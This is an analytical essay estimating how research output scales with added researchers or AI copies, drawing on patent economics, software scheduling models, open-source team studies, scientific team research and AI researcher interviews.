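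The failures of long chains of reasoning are weak evidence against speed. A copy that thinks ten times faster can clear its notes when it gets stuck and start again, making ten fresh attempts in the time ten slower copies take to make one each. It can use either several short attempts or one long chain, depending on the task, while the slower copies don't have time for the long chain.

Long chains also do better when a model has learned to check and correct its work. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model and tested it on 456 hard programming problems. With 160,000 tokens per problem, it solved about 49% by revising a single attempt and 45% by making separate attempts. With more revision, the score levelled off at about 55% after roughly 500,000 tokens. Running 16 such chains in parallel raised it to 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens per problem. At 100 tokens a second, a single copy would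 need 21 hours to write that much, while 16 copies would need about 80 minutes.

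## Estimating duplicated effort from economic data

Copies of a model working separately on a problem often repeat one another's mistakes because none has access to the others' attempts. Researchers at rival companies can duplicate work for a similar reason. Economists have studied this duplication by modelling how researchers choose projects and by comparing countries' research effort with the number of new ideas they produce.

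### Choosing projects at random

Suppose a field has M equally promising projects, and each of n researchers picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that any one researcher passes over a given project is 1 − 1/M. The chance that all n of them pass it over is (1 − 1/M)^n, which is close to e^(−n/M) when M is large. The expected number of projects that somebody works on is therefore:

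distinct projects ≈ M(1 − e^(−n/M))

If 1,000 researchers each independently pick one of 1,000 projects at random, they will cover about 632 projects, and the other 368 researchers will repeat someone else's work. Ten thousand researchers will cover nearly all 1,000 projects, so a tenfold increase in staff produces only 1.6 times as many results.

The value of λ that fits a small increase from a given starting point is (n/M) / (e^(n/M) − 1), which falls quickly as n/M rises.

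| Researchers, with 1,000 projects | n/M | Distinct projects | Share of effort duplicated | Local λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 95 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 393 | 21% | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 632 | 37% | 0.58 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 950 | 68% | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 10 | Almost 1,000 | 90% | Below 0.001 |

A constant λ approximates this curve only over a limited range. Someone who measured λ while the field grew from 100 to 200 researchers would get about 0.93, but using that value to predict what 10,000 researchers could do would give a badly wrong answer.

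Coordination helps most when there are about as many researchers as projects. If 1,000 researchers divided 1,000 projects perfectly, they would cover all of them instead of 632. But 10,000 researchers would gain almost nothing by coordinating, because they would cover nearly every project anyway.

Real projects aren't equally attractive, which can make duplication worse. If half of 1,000 researchers choose among the 100 most fashionable projects and the rest choose among the other 900, they will cover about 483 projects instead of 632. The loss in value may be smaller than that if projects are fashionable because they matter more.

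The number of projects also changes over time, since discoveries lead to new things to try. If M doubles whenever n doubles, twice as many researchers produce twice as many results and there is no penalty. The size of the penalty therefore depends partly on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the number of projects.

### Firms racing for the same idea

*Coordination frictions and economic growth* (Gabrovski 2022) models a whole economy in which firms choose research ideas at random. Each firm pays to enter research and picks one idea from a shared pool. If several firms pick the same idea, each has an equal chance of getting the patent and the rest get nothing. The number of firms working on an idea follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random choices land on the same target. Its mean is n/M, the number of firms per idea. The pool grows because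 each patented idea opens up more than one new project. When nobody picks an idea, the economy loses a new product, and the projects that would have followed from it are delayed.

In a 2018 version of *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth*, Gabrovski chose values for the model's parameters and calculated these losses. In the model, about 39% of innovations were duplicates, and the economy grew two-thirds as fast as it would have if firms had coordinated. These results imply about 1.1 firms per idea, with no firm working on a third of the ideas. At that ratio, the local λ is about 0.55 if the pool of ideas stays the same size.

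Better information would remove little of the duplication. In the model, even if every firm knew what its rivals were working on, 31% of innovations would still be duplicates, because a firm can profit from entering a race it has a fair chance of winning. The main benefit of coordination in the model is that firms would work on ideas they would otherwise neglect. The duplication that remains under full information suggests that AI companies competing for the same breakthroughs might duplicate a lot of work even if they kept no secrets from each other. A single company has more control over duplication because it can assign its researchers to different projects.

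Competition can also make λ much higher for one firm than for its whole field. Suppose 1,000 researchers choose at random among 1,000 projects, and ten of them work for the same firm. If the firm hires ten more, who also choose at random, its expected number of patents rises from 6.3 to 12.6. The expected number of distinct discoveries in the field rises by only 3.7, because rivals would otherwise have won some of the firm's new patents. A study of individual firms could therefore find a λ close to 1 even if the field's λ is below 0.6.

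### How often inventors collide

Inventors sometimes duplicate each other's work, as the model assumes. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray filed a similar application only hours later. If either had given up, a telephone patent might have been delayed by only a few hours. Gabrovski also cites the legal scholar Mark Lemley, who collected evidence that virtually every major historical invention, including the steam engine, the cotton gin and the laser, came from several groups at about the same time.

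More recent examples are less famous. The US patent office rejected most of the claims in a 2013 Siemens application for a medical scanner because Philips had made similar innovations. It rejected all twelve claims in a 2012 Google application because of work by Yahoo, Microsoft and Comscore. The companies would have had trouble avoiding this overlap, since firms often keep their research secret. In one survey that Gabrovski cites, 67% of firms that do research rated trade secrets as somewhat or highly important.

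These cases show that duplication happens, but not how common it is. Researchers have looked at patent "interferences", which the US patent office used to declare when two inventors filed for the same thing within about three months of each other. Cohen and Ishii found that some patents from 1988 to 1996 went through this process. But counting interferences misses any team that dropped a project after a rival finished first.

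It also misses duplicated failures, because firms don't patent dead ends. Akcigit and Liu modelled firms that keep their failures secret, so that rivals waste money repeating them. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) mentions this as a possible reason for the poor record of drug research. From 1970 to 2015, the industry's research effort rose about ninefold, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. New drugs may instead have become harder to find.

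### From a theoretical allowance to an estimate

In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. Jones's 1995 model allows for duplication by raising the number of researchers to the power λ. *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (Herzer, 2020) explains that long-run growth in such a model depends only on the ratio of λ to β, so the theory doesn't require a precise value of λ.

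The value of λ matters more to someone deciding how much an economy should spend on research. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 2000) models duplication alongside three other effects. Firms capture only part of the value of their discoveries, they aren't paid for later discoveries that build on theirs, and they profit from taking customers away from older products. The first two effects lead firms to do too little research, while the third and duplication lead them to do too much. With realistic parameter values, firms in the model typically did too little research, and they did too much only when duplication was severe. A very low λ would therefore matter for policy if it were correct, but the model doesn't measure λ directly.

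To do that, economists usually estimate an equation like this one:

log(new ideas) = constant + (1 − β) × log(stock of knowledge) + λ × log(research input)

Economists often use new patents as a measure of new ideas, and past patents as a measure of the stock of knowledge. Suppose two countries have the same stock of knowledge, but one does twice as much research. If it gets 15% more patents, λ is about 0.2, and if it gets 68% more, λ is about 0.75. In principle, this comparison can separate λ from β, because countries with similar stocks of knowledge do different amounts of research.

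Estimates of λ vary widely. Among the studies Herzer reviews, three papers, by Venturini and by Ang and Madsen, put λ below 0.1. Most of the others find much higher values, some above 1.

### The average estimate is about 0.2

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines the published estimates in a meta-regression. This technique takes a weighted average of comparable results from different studies, then tests whether features of the studies, such as the data they used, explain why some found larger effects than others (*Meta-regression analysis*, IZA World of Labor). The literature it draws on includes comparisons of rich countries, of East Asian economies, and of regions within Spain and the rest of Europe.

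The average value of λ was around 0.2, which implies a very large penalty. Doubling the amount of research would raise the flow of new ideas by only 15%, and doubling the flow would require 32 times as much research. Forecasters of AI progress usually assume a much smaller penalty. The models from the AI Futures Project, Forethought and Davidson use values of 0.5 to 0.7, which imply that doubling research would raise the flow by 41% to 62%.

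Several features of the studies help explain the spread. Estimates tend to be higher when the study:

- measures research input by labour;
- includes links between countries, such as trade;
- uses population to represent the pool of knowledge;
- uses instrumental variables, a technique that looks for outside causes of changes in research input.

They tend to be lower when a study uses population to measure research input, or when it includes only rich countries.

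Some of these patterns suggest that 0.2 is too low. A noisy measure of research pulls the estimated λ towards zero, because some of the measured differences in research are errors, which have no effect on patents. Population is a particularly noisy measure, since most people aren't researchers. Instrumental variables can correct for noise, which would explain why they give higher estimates. The estimates for rich countries may be lower because these countries do the most research, which would put them further along the curve in the random-choice model, where each extra researcher adds less. Rich countries also resemble one another more, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

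Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, which occurs when journals or researchers favour certain results. A common sign is that imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, because an imprecise estimate must be large to be statistically significant. This bias would make the published average too high, whereas noisy measures of research make it too low, and the two errors may not cancel out.

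### Why these regressions can mislead

Patents are a poor measure of new ideas. Herzer calculates that the US stock of patent applications grew by 2.8% a year from 1980 to 2014. If each patent had added equally to knowledge, output per worker should have grown by about 4.3% a year, but it grew by 1.6%. Companies may patent more for legal reasons as their research budgets grow, which would make λ look too high. They may keep some of their best discoveries secret, which would make λ look too low.

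Research input is just as hard to measure, because spending on research rises with salaries even if nobody does more research. Bloom and colleagues correct for this using the earnings of college graduates. In their online appendix, they note that the average graduate may become less talented as more people attend college. If so, the wage of an equally talented graduate rose faster than the average graduate's wage, and research grew less than they estimated.

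Their check for this problem adds one percentage point a year to wage growth, which lowers β for the US economy since 1930 from 3.1 to 2.5. Changing λ from 1 to 0.75 has almost the same effect, lowering β to 2.4. A modest error in measuring research can therefore change β about as much as the duplication that economists are trying to detect.

A country that does little research can also use discoveries made elsewhere, and its inventors may patent improvements to them. This makes differences in research between countries look less important than they are, which may be why Sequeira and Neves find higher values of λ in studies that account for links between countries. The relevant λ for a forecast of worldwide AI progress is the one for the whole field, including what each company learns from its competitors.

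A low estimate can reflect an effect other than duplication. Some growth models assume that a larger economy has more kinds of products and must spread its research across them. Twice as many researchers working on twice as many products won't improve each one any faster. Ang and Madsen's 2011 study found no positive effect from the amount of research alone, but did find one from research relative to the size of the economy. An AI company that adds researchers to improve a single model wouldn't have to spread them across products, so an estimate that includes this effect would exaggerate the company's parallelization penalty.

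Another problem is that research and patents have both grown for decades. Any two series that rise steadily will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other, which statisticians call spurious regression. A common safeguard is to test for cointegration, which means checking whether the two series return to a stable relationship after they drift apart. Of the seven studies in Herzer's review that estimate an equation like the one above, only two ran these tests on all their variables. One estimated λ to be below 0.1, and the other had mixed results, with some coefficients above 1 and others negative.

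Even a sound test of this kind may not reveal λ. Herzer measures technology by productivity rather than patents, and research input by the number of researchers rather than spending. But the long-run relationship between technology and researchers gives only the ratio λ/β, so it cannot separate λ from β.

Even a perfect estimate of λ would usually cover all research inputs together, because a bigger research budget pays for more laboratories as well as more scientists. With a labour share of 0.5, a λ of 0.2 would then mean an exponent on labour alone of only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

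### Where three-quarters comes from

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses a λ of 0.75 to forecast how AI might speed up technological progress as a whole. At that value, 100 times as much research effort makes progress about 30 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the figure from Bloom and colleagues but describe it as an assumption, because it is hard to separate λ from β in the data. They also cite Jones and Williams for some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

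They have another reason to expect a high value for AI. Economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect comes from researchers' average ability declining. The most talented people tend to go into research first, so later recruits add less even if they never repeat anyone's work. Identical AI copies wouldn't have this problem. If half the gap between 0.75 and 1 came from falling ability, the value for copies would be about 0.88. The same correction would raise 0.2 to 0.6.

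MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Making progress ten times as fast immediately would require about 22 times as much research effort if λ is 0.75, 100 times if λ is 0.5, and 100,000 times if λ is 0.2. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold in total. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress at the usual rate, before allowing for slow experiments and limited equipment.

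The conclusion holds if λ is moderately lower, but not if it is 0.2. With λ at 0.5 and β adjusted to fit the same historical growth, the scenario produces roughly 220 years of progress, compared with roughly 60 with λ at 0.2. Someone who trusts the average from the patent studies should therefore doubt that this scenario would deliver a century of progress in a decade, even with ten million times as much research.

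### What range the data support

When the amount of research increases by a few times, the economic evidence is consistent with values of λ from about 0.2 to 0.75. The upper half of that range seems more likely for AI research, because noisy data and ideas from abroad both bias the estimates downward, and identical AI copies wouldn't become less able as more are added, as human recruits do. But the evidence for this is indirect. A forecaster who uses 0.6 should also test 0.3, and shouldn't describe either as an established empirical result.

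Extrapolating to large increases requires more caution, because the historical data contain nothing like them. The number of researchers in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and about 2015. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort rose about 20-fold, but over more than 80 years, giving discoveries plenty of time to open up new projects. AI companies might multiply their research labour by 30 within months.

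MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would happen if λ fell as the number of researchers grew. In an alternative they credit to Trammell, the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. The table compares this logarithmic model with a constant λ and with random choice from a fixed list of projects. All three start with a local λ of 0.75, and none accounts for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

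| Increase in researchers | Pace with constant λ | Pace with logarithmic returns | Pace with random choice from a fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 30 times | 12.8 times | 3.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 10 million times | About 178,000 times | 13 times | 2.4 times |

Data from a field that had doubled in size could hardly distinguish between these possibilities. With 30 times as many researchers, however, the choice of curve changes the answer by a factor of five, which is more than changing a constant λ from 0.3 to 0.75 would. The fixed list is probably too pessimistic, since some of the new researchers' discoveries would suggest further projects. The size of the error depends on how quickly those projects would appear after a sudden arrival of AI copies, which we can't estimate from national patent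 records from a period of gradual growth.

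## Estimating coordination costs from scientific and software teams

A company that adds AI copies will face problems that national patent records hardly capture, such as explaining a half-finished project to new workers. Software managers have argued about these problems since 1975, when Frederick Brooks published *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book of essays that drew on his experience managing operating system development at IBM. Its best-known claim, Brooks's law, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

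### Why adding people can slow a project

Brooks argued that people and months aren't interchangeable because some tasks can't be divided, newcomers need training, and larger teams spend more time communicating. His book gives pregnancy as an example of a task that can't be divided, since it takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

The time a team spends communicating can grow faster than the team. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 and 100 people form 4,950. Suppose everyone spends 1% of their time keeping up with each colleague. The team then does as much work as n × (1 − 0.01(n − 1)) people who never have to communicate. Ten people do the work of about nine, 50 do the work of 25.5, and 100 do the work of one. The local λ falls from 0.89 for a team of ten to 0.34 for a team of 40, and reaches zero at about 50.

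Organizations avoid most of this overhead by limiting who needs to talk to whom. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, but if they work in 100 teams of ten and only the team leaders talk to other teams, just 9,450 pairs need to communicate. Brooks favoured what he called surgical teams. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) explains that in these teams a few specialists make most of the changes to the code and everyone else supports them. The formula for pairs therefore describes a badly organized company better than a typical one.

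Training delays a project even if the newcomers eventually help. In an example much like one that Brooks gives, three people plan to do twelve person-months of work in four months, but after two months they have completed only three person-months and nine remain. Their manager hires two more people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. Only two people make progress that month, which leaves seven person-months of work. The team of five then needs another 1.4 months and finishes 4.4 months after the project began.

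That is later than planned but earlier than the five months the original three would have needed. Hiring makes this project later only if dividing the work again and coordinating a larger team add more than three person-months of work. Brooks's law is therefore a claim about how much extra work hiring creates on projects that are already late. Hiring at the start leaves more time to make up for the work lost to training. For the same reason, an estimate of λ made just after a burst of hiring will be too low for a workforce that stays.

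### The fifth power in Putnam's equation

Software managers often estimate schedules with formulas that relate a project's size, staff and duration, and these formulas imply values of λ. Lawrence Putnam, a consultant who had studied the staffing of several hundred projects, proposed an influential one in 1978:

size = constant × effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3)

Size is the number of lines of code, effort is the total person-years, and the constant depends on a company's tools and methods. For a project of fixed size, effort is proportional to 1/time^4. The average number of staff is effort divided by time, so it is proportional to 1/time^5. Finishing in half the time would take 2^5, or 32, times as many people, so λ is 1/5, or 0.2.

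Putnam's *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate* applies the equation to a system of about 98,000 lines. Building it in two years would take 23.6 person-years of development and cost $1.18 million, while building it in 1.81 years would take 35.4 person-years and cost $1.77 million. The shorter schedule raises the average staff by 66%, from about 12 to 20, but the work goes only 10% faster. Putnam attributed this steep cost to Brooks's law. He also set 1.81 years as the shortest possible schedule for the system, so he didn't intend the equation for estimating what 32 times as many programmers could do.

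The exponent rests on very little data. *Putnam's software equation debunked* (Shape of Code, 2024) traces it to a chart of 13 projects on which Putnam plotted productivity (lines of code divided by effort) against what he called difficulty (effort divided by the square of the time). He drew three lines through the points, and the main one, fitted to nine projects, showed productivity proportional to difficulty to the power −2/3. Substituting the two definitions gives the software equation.

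Small changes to the line change λ considerably. If productivity falls with difficulty to the power q, the same algebra gives:

λ = (1 − q)/(1 + q)

A q of 2/3 gives 0.2, while a q of 1/2 gives 0.33. Nine points can't reliably distinguish between them.

A q near 2/3 could also arise without any trade-off, because effort is in the denominator of one ratio and the numerator of the other. A project with unusually high effort will therefore look both unproductive and difficult. If size, effort and time were unrelated random numbers, and effort varied three times as much as time on a logarithmic scale, a fitted line would have a q of 9/13, or 0.69. In *Putnam's Effort-Duration Trade-Off Law*, Suelmann (2014) found in simulations of this kind that Putnam's method produced a trade-off from unrelated random numbers. He concluded that the equation has no credibility and that people should stop using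 it.

Other projects don't show the pattern either. Shape of Code plotted productivity against Putnam's measure of difficulty for 47 commercial projects that Ross Jeffery examined in 1987, and the points looked randomly scattered. Jeffery's own regression found that productivity varied inversely with effort to the power 0.47 and time to the power 0.05. For a system of fixed size, that makes effort almost independent of the schedule and gives a λ of about 1.1.

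That figure isn't trustworthy either, because a project that runs into trouble takes more time and more effort than planned, which can hide the extra effort caused by hurrying. But Jeffery's data rule out treating Putnam's fifth power as a general law of software.

Putnam later wrote that data from some 400 systems supported his equation, and an article in Communications of the ACM argues that other estimation models support a trade-off of the same general form. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it appears, because their designers may have started from the same assumption. Another article in Communications of the ACM reaches a more defensible, qualitative conclusion that managers can shorten a project by adding people, but only within limits.

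### Other estimates of the cost of hurrying

COCOMO II, a widely used model by Barry Boehm and colleagues, implies a smaller penalty than Putnam's. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) uses COCOMO II's formulas to estimate how long a company would need to replace a piece of software. In the model, cutting a schedule to 75% of its normal length multiplies effort by 1.43. Working 1.33 times as fast therefore requires an average staff 1.9 times as large (1.43/0.75), which gives a λ of about 0.45.

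*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of the research, lists 12 models that specify how compressing a schedule affects effort. Effort rises in eight of them, falls in two, and can do either in the other two. The data from real projects conflict much more. The review describes a study of 58 projects in which schedule pressure was associated with less effort, and another study in which it was associated with higher costs.

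One reason for the conflict is that managers can respond to a deadline without hiring anyone. Their existing staff may work harder, or skip tests and documentation, so the project looks efficient until the software needs repair. In one study the review covers, projects with the most tasks running at once had 47% more expected defects than those with the fewest. Forecasters using such data to estimate λ should check that the faster projects delivered software of the same quality.

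Some tasks gain from parallel work even when total effort stays the same. Mika Mäntylä and Juha Itkonen ran an experiment in which people looked for software defects with or without time pressure. They calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than unhurried testers using the same total effort. This work is much easier to divide than writing one program together because the testers didn't have to build on one another's work, though somebody would have to remove the duplicate reports.

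### Why a larger project has a higher exponent than a rushed one

Putnam's equation and COCOMO II both give a much higher λ if a company uses its extra staff to build something larger instead of finishing the same thing sooner. *Impossible region revisited*, from Putnam's company QSM, explains that Putnam and Boehm separately found that a project's duration rises with roughly the cube root of its effort. A project with eight times the effort therefore takes about twice as long, with about four times the staff.

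Putnam's equation implies that such a project would produce about five times as much code, or 2.5 times as much per month. Four times the staff for 2.5 times the output gives a λ of 0.67. In COCOMO II, the result depends on how quickly effort rises with size. If effort is proportional to size to the power 1.1, a project with ten times the effort has 4.8 times the staff and produces 3.9 times as much code per month, so λ is about 0.87.

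| What the extra staff do | λ in Putnam's equation | λ in COCOMO II |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the same project sooner | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Build a larger project | 0.67 | About 0.87 |
| Build separate projects of the same kind | 1 | 1 |

A larger project usually has more pieces that people can build at the same time, but adding people to rush a project leaves its pieces and its chain of dependent steps unchanged, so each added person has less useful work to do. If a company starts ten projects with ten separate teams, no team has to wait for another, and λ is 1 when output means the number of finished projects.

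(The cube-root rule compares projects of different sizes on normal schedules. It doesn't mean that putting eight times the effort into one project will make it take twice as long. For agile development, in which programmers deliver software in small steps, *A Hybrid Simulation Model for Open Software Development Processes* (2021) describes a variant of COCOMO II that uses a square root instead.)

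The right λ for AI research therefore depends on what the extra copies would do. If the company needs one breakthrough, such as a training method that several later steps depend on, the values for a rushed project are more relevant. If progress comes from hundreds of small, separate improvements, λ could be much closer to 1. But separate research projects aren't as independent as separate software products. Two teams may discover the same improvement, and two improvements to the same model may not work together, so the λ of 1 in the table is too optimistic for a whole research programme.

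### What open-source projects show

Studies of open-source software don't rely on a schedule formula, because anyone can download a project's complete history and count who changed what. But two groups of researchers who had worked at ETH Zürich used such histories and reached opposite conclusions.

Didier Sornette's group studied 164 projects and classified 104 of them as superlinear, meaning output rose more than proportionally with the number of contributors. Ingo Scholtes's group studied 58 projects and found that output rose less than proportionally in all of them. Psychologists call this fall in individual productivity the Ringelmann effect, after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported it in 1913. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), by Thomas Maillart and Sornette, suggested that the two groups had studied different kinds of projects. Most of Sornette's had fewer than 50 contributors, while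 Scholtes had deliberately chosen larger ones.

Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. Sornette's method made 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects look superlinear, while Scholtes's method made 130 of the 159 projects available from Sornette's sample look sublinear. The method therefore mattered more than the choice of projects.

They found a problem with each method. Sornette's group had dropped results that weren't statistically significant, which removed many of the cases in which team size made little difference. Including the dropped results raised the number of sublinear projects across the two samples from 4 to 30. Scholtes's group had counted code from a project's first days on the website GitHub, when one or two people often upload work that a larger team did earlier. Dropping the first 330 days raised the number of superlinear projects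 from 29 to 76. Even after both corrections, the methods disagreed about many projects.

The two groups counted contributors over different lengths of time, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Sornette's group counted contributors and changes over five days. A busy week, such as the one before a release, brings in more people and more changes from each of them, so the data can look superlinear even if people don't make one another more productive. Scholtes's group counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, which makes a team look large and unproductive if many people contributed once and left.

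Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, addressed several of these problems with a sample of 201 projects with between two and 1,711 contributors. They merged the accounts of people who used several names, removed the largest and smallest changes to the code, and chose similar numbers of projects from most size ranges. They also tried several measures of output, all of which showed individual productivity falling as teams grew.

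In their fullest comparison, doubling a team's size was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in output per member. Total output would therefore rise by 40% to 56%, which gives a λ between 0.49 and 0.64. These are the best-documented values from software teams, and they are close to what several forecasters of AI progress assume.

The values don't include the whole effect of adding people, because Gote and colleagues held constant how many colleagues' code each person edited and how often people edited code that someone else had written. Editing other people's code was associated with much lower productivity, so if larger teams have to do more of it, the values understate the productivity lost to coordination. Editing the code of many different colleagues was associated with higher productivity, so holding that constant has the opposite effect. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation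 in productivity, while team size and the two measures of collaboration together explained close to half.

A second limitation is that lines and characters measure activity better than value. A change that makes a program ten times faster may take one line. Open-source teams also include volunteers who contribute very little, so doubling the number of contributors may far less than double the total working hours, which would make λ look too low. Company data might avoid this problem, but Gut and Goldman report that Luigi Lavazza and colleagues usually couldn't detect an advantage or disadvantage of scale in industrial projects with statistical confidence.

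### Where the 0.4 may come from

Greenblatt has used a λ of 0.4 as roughly the harshest penalty he had heard of. He said he believed it came from studies of software engineering, but didn't name them. The closest value among the schedule models is COCOMO II's 0.45, and the lowest value that fits the results of Gote and colleagues is 0.49.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses the same value, about 0.4, for the returns to human labour in software research and attributes it to a study of the chess program Stockfish. That study, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), found statistically significant evidence that more research input led to faster progress in computer chess, but calls the evidence weak because the data couldn't show which one caused the other. Greenblatt may have had this work in mind, though the study covers research progress in one program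 and doesn't compare teams of different sizes.

GATE multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 because spending more on research doesn't buy proportionally more labour. The result, 0.14, is an exponent on spending. Using it as λ for AI copies would make the penalty far too large, since a company that runs twice as many copies has already bought the extra labour.

Based on the software evidence, 0.4 is a reasonable value for a company rushing one project, but low for a company whose researchers can work on many projects. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* similarly varies the value, using about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. None of the software data covers a jump as large as the second.

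### Larger scientific teams

Science provides evidence about discoveries, which matter more than lines of code for forecasting AI research. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000.

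These figures don't give a reliable exponent. If a paper with four authors took four times as much work as a paper with one and was 2.1 times as valuable, λ would be about 0.54. But authors usually work on several papers at once, and some do far more of the work than others, so the number of authors doesn't measure effort. Citations don't measure value reliably either, because four authors have more colleagues who know about their paper and more later papers of their own in which to cite it.

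Studies of research groups come closer to measuring output per member. *Research groups: How big should they be?* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) examined 398 life-science group leaders in Britain. Larger groups published more papers, but groups twice the size published less than twice as many. Cook et al. concluded that funders would get more papers by supporting more leaders with small groups, unless a junior researcher cost less than a fifth as much as a leader.

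One explanation is that a leader has limited time to decide what to try and to check the results. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) models this by making output depend on both a leader's judgement and the work that others carry out. With one leader, doubling the others' work raises output by about 52% at his main setting, an exponent of 0.6. He assumes this exponent, with a range of 0.4 to 0.8, and doesn't estimate it from data. If the extra work comes with a second leader of equal ability, output doubles. Under this model, λ could depend on whether a company adds only assistants or also adds people who can direct research.

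Larger teams may also produce a different kind of research. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They scored how disruptive each paper was by checking whether later work that cited it also cited its references. A paper scores close to 1 if later work cites it but not its references, which suggests that it replaced what came before, and close to −1 if later work cites both, which suggests that it developed existing ideas. As team size increased from one to 50, the average paper's disruption score fell by about 70 percentiles.

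Critics doubt that the score measures disruption. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024) that longer reference lists lower the score, because later authors have more chances to cite one of a paper's references if it has 60 than if it has ten. If large teams write longer reference lists, they will look less disruptive even when their ideas are just as new. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that papers whose references are missing from a database can mistakenly receive the highest possible score. These problems weaken the evidence that team size itself makes research less original.

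### Larger scientific fields

A field can have coordination costs even if every team in it is small, because researchers must find and read one another's work. Johan Chu and James Evans studied this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous. The list of most-cited papers changed more slowly, and a new paper was less likely to ever join it.

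Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known work, so good ideas fail to attract attention. This would lower λ for the field as a whole. But large fields also tend to be older. If their most important discoveries came early, the same papers would stay the most cited because later discoveries were harder to make, which is an effect of β. Citation records alone can't separate these explanations, and slower turnover among the most cited papers doesn't show how much the underlying science slowed.

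### What a cleaner test would need

Most of these studies compare teams that differ in more than size. Managers may assign more people to harder projects, which makes large teams look less productive, while successful projects attract contributors and funding, which creates the opposite bias. Wu, Wang and Evans compared the same scientists when they worked in teams of different sizes, and most of the difference in disruption between small and large teams remained. This comparison controls for permanent differences between people, but a scientist may still join a large team for one kind of problem and work alone on another.

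The migration of many Soviet mathematicians to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed gives better evidence, because the change was sudden and came from outside. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped with the newcomers' to those whose specialities didn't. The first group became less productive, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. Taken literally, this suggests a λ close to zero. But universities had a limited number of jobs, so the newcomers partly replaced American researchers instead of adding to them.

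An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning researchers to teams of, say, one, four and 16, and giving every team a comparable problem. Measuring how long each team took to reach the same result would test λ more directly than counting papers or code. Some teams would receive the same experiment compute per person and others the same total, to separate coordination costs from a shortage of compute. The experiment would also have to run long enough for the initial slowdown from training to fade, and be repeated with several independent projects per team, a case where λ could be about twice as high according to the schedule models. Using groups of AI agents would be much cheaper than paying dozens of scientists to solve the same problems repeatedly, which few employers would do.

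## Using expert estimates and thought experiments

Asking AI researchers what they expect is much quicker than running a controlled experiment on teams, and their answers concern AI research directly. But interviewers have usually asked about several changes at once, such as more researchers who also think faster, so the answers are hard to turn into a value for λ.

### Interviews with five AI researchers

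In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 equally skilled AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each person at their company. In this scenario, experiment compute kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough extra compute to run the copies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) published the answers.

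Each researcher picked one of their own projects that had taken at least a month, and could say how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how long the company would take to make the progress it would normally make in, for example, 3, 10 or 30 years. Finally, the interviewers asked them to estimate four possible gains: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments, and better allocation of staff and chips. The last column below shows the product of each researcher's four estimates.

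| Researcher | Speed-up of one project | Speed-up of overall progress | Four gains multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | Gave figures for only one gain |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times | 400 to 20,000 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years' progress, about 3 times over 10 | 4 to 25 times from two gains alone |
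| 5 | No estimate | 3 times over 3 years' progress, 5 to 10 times over 10 | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

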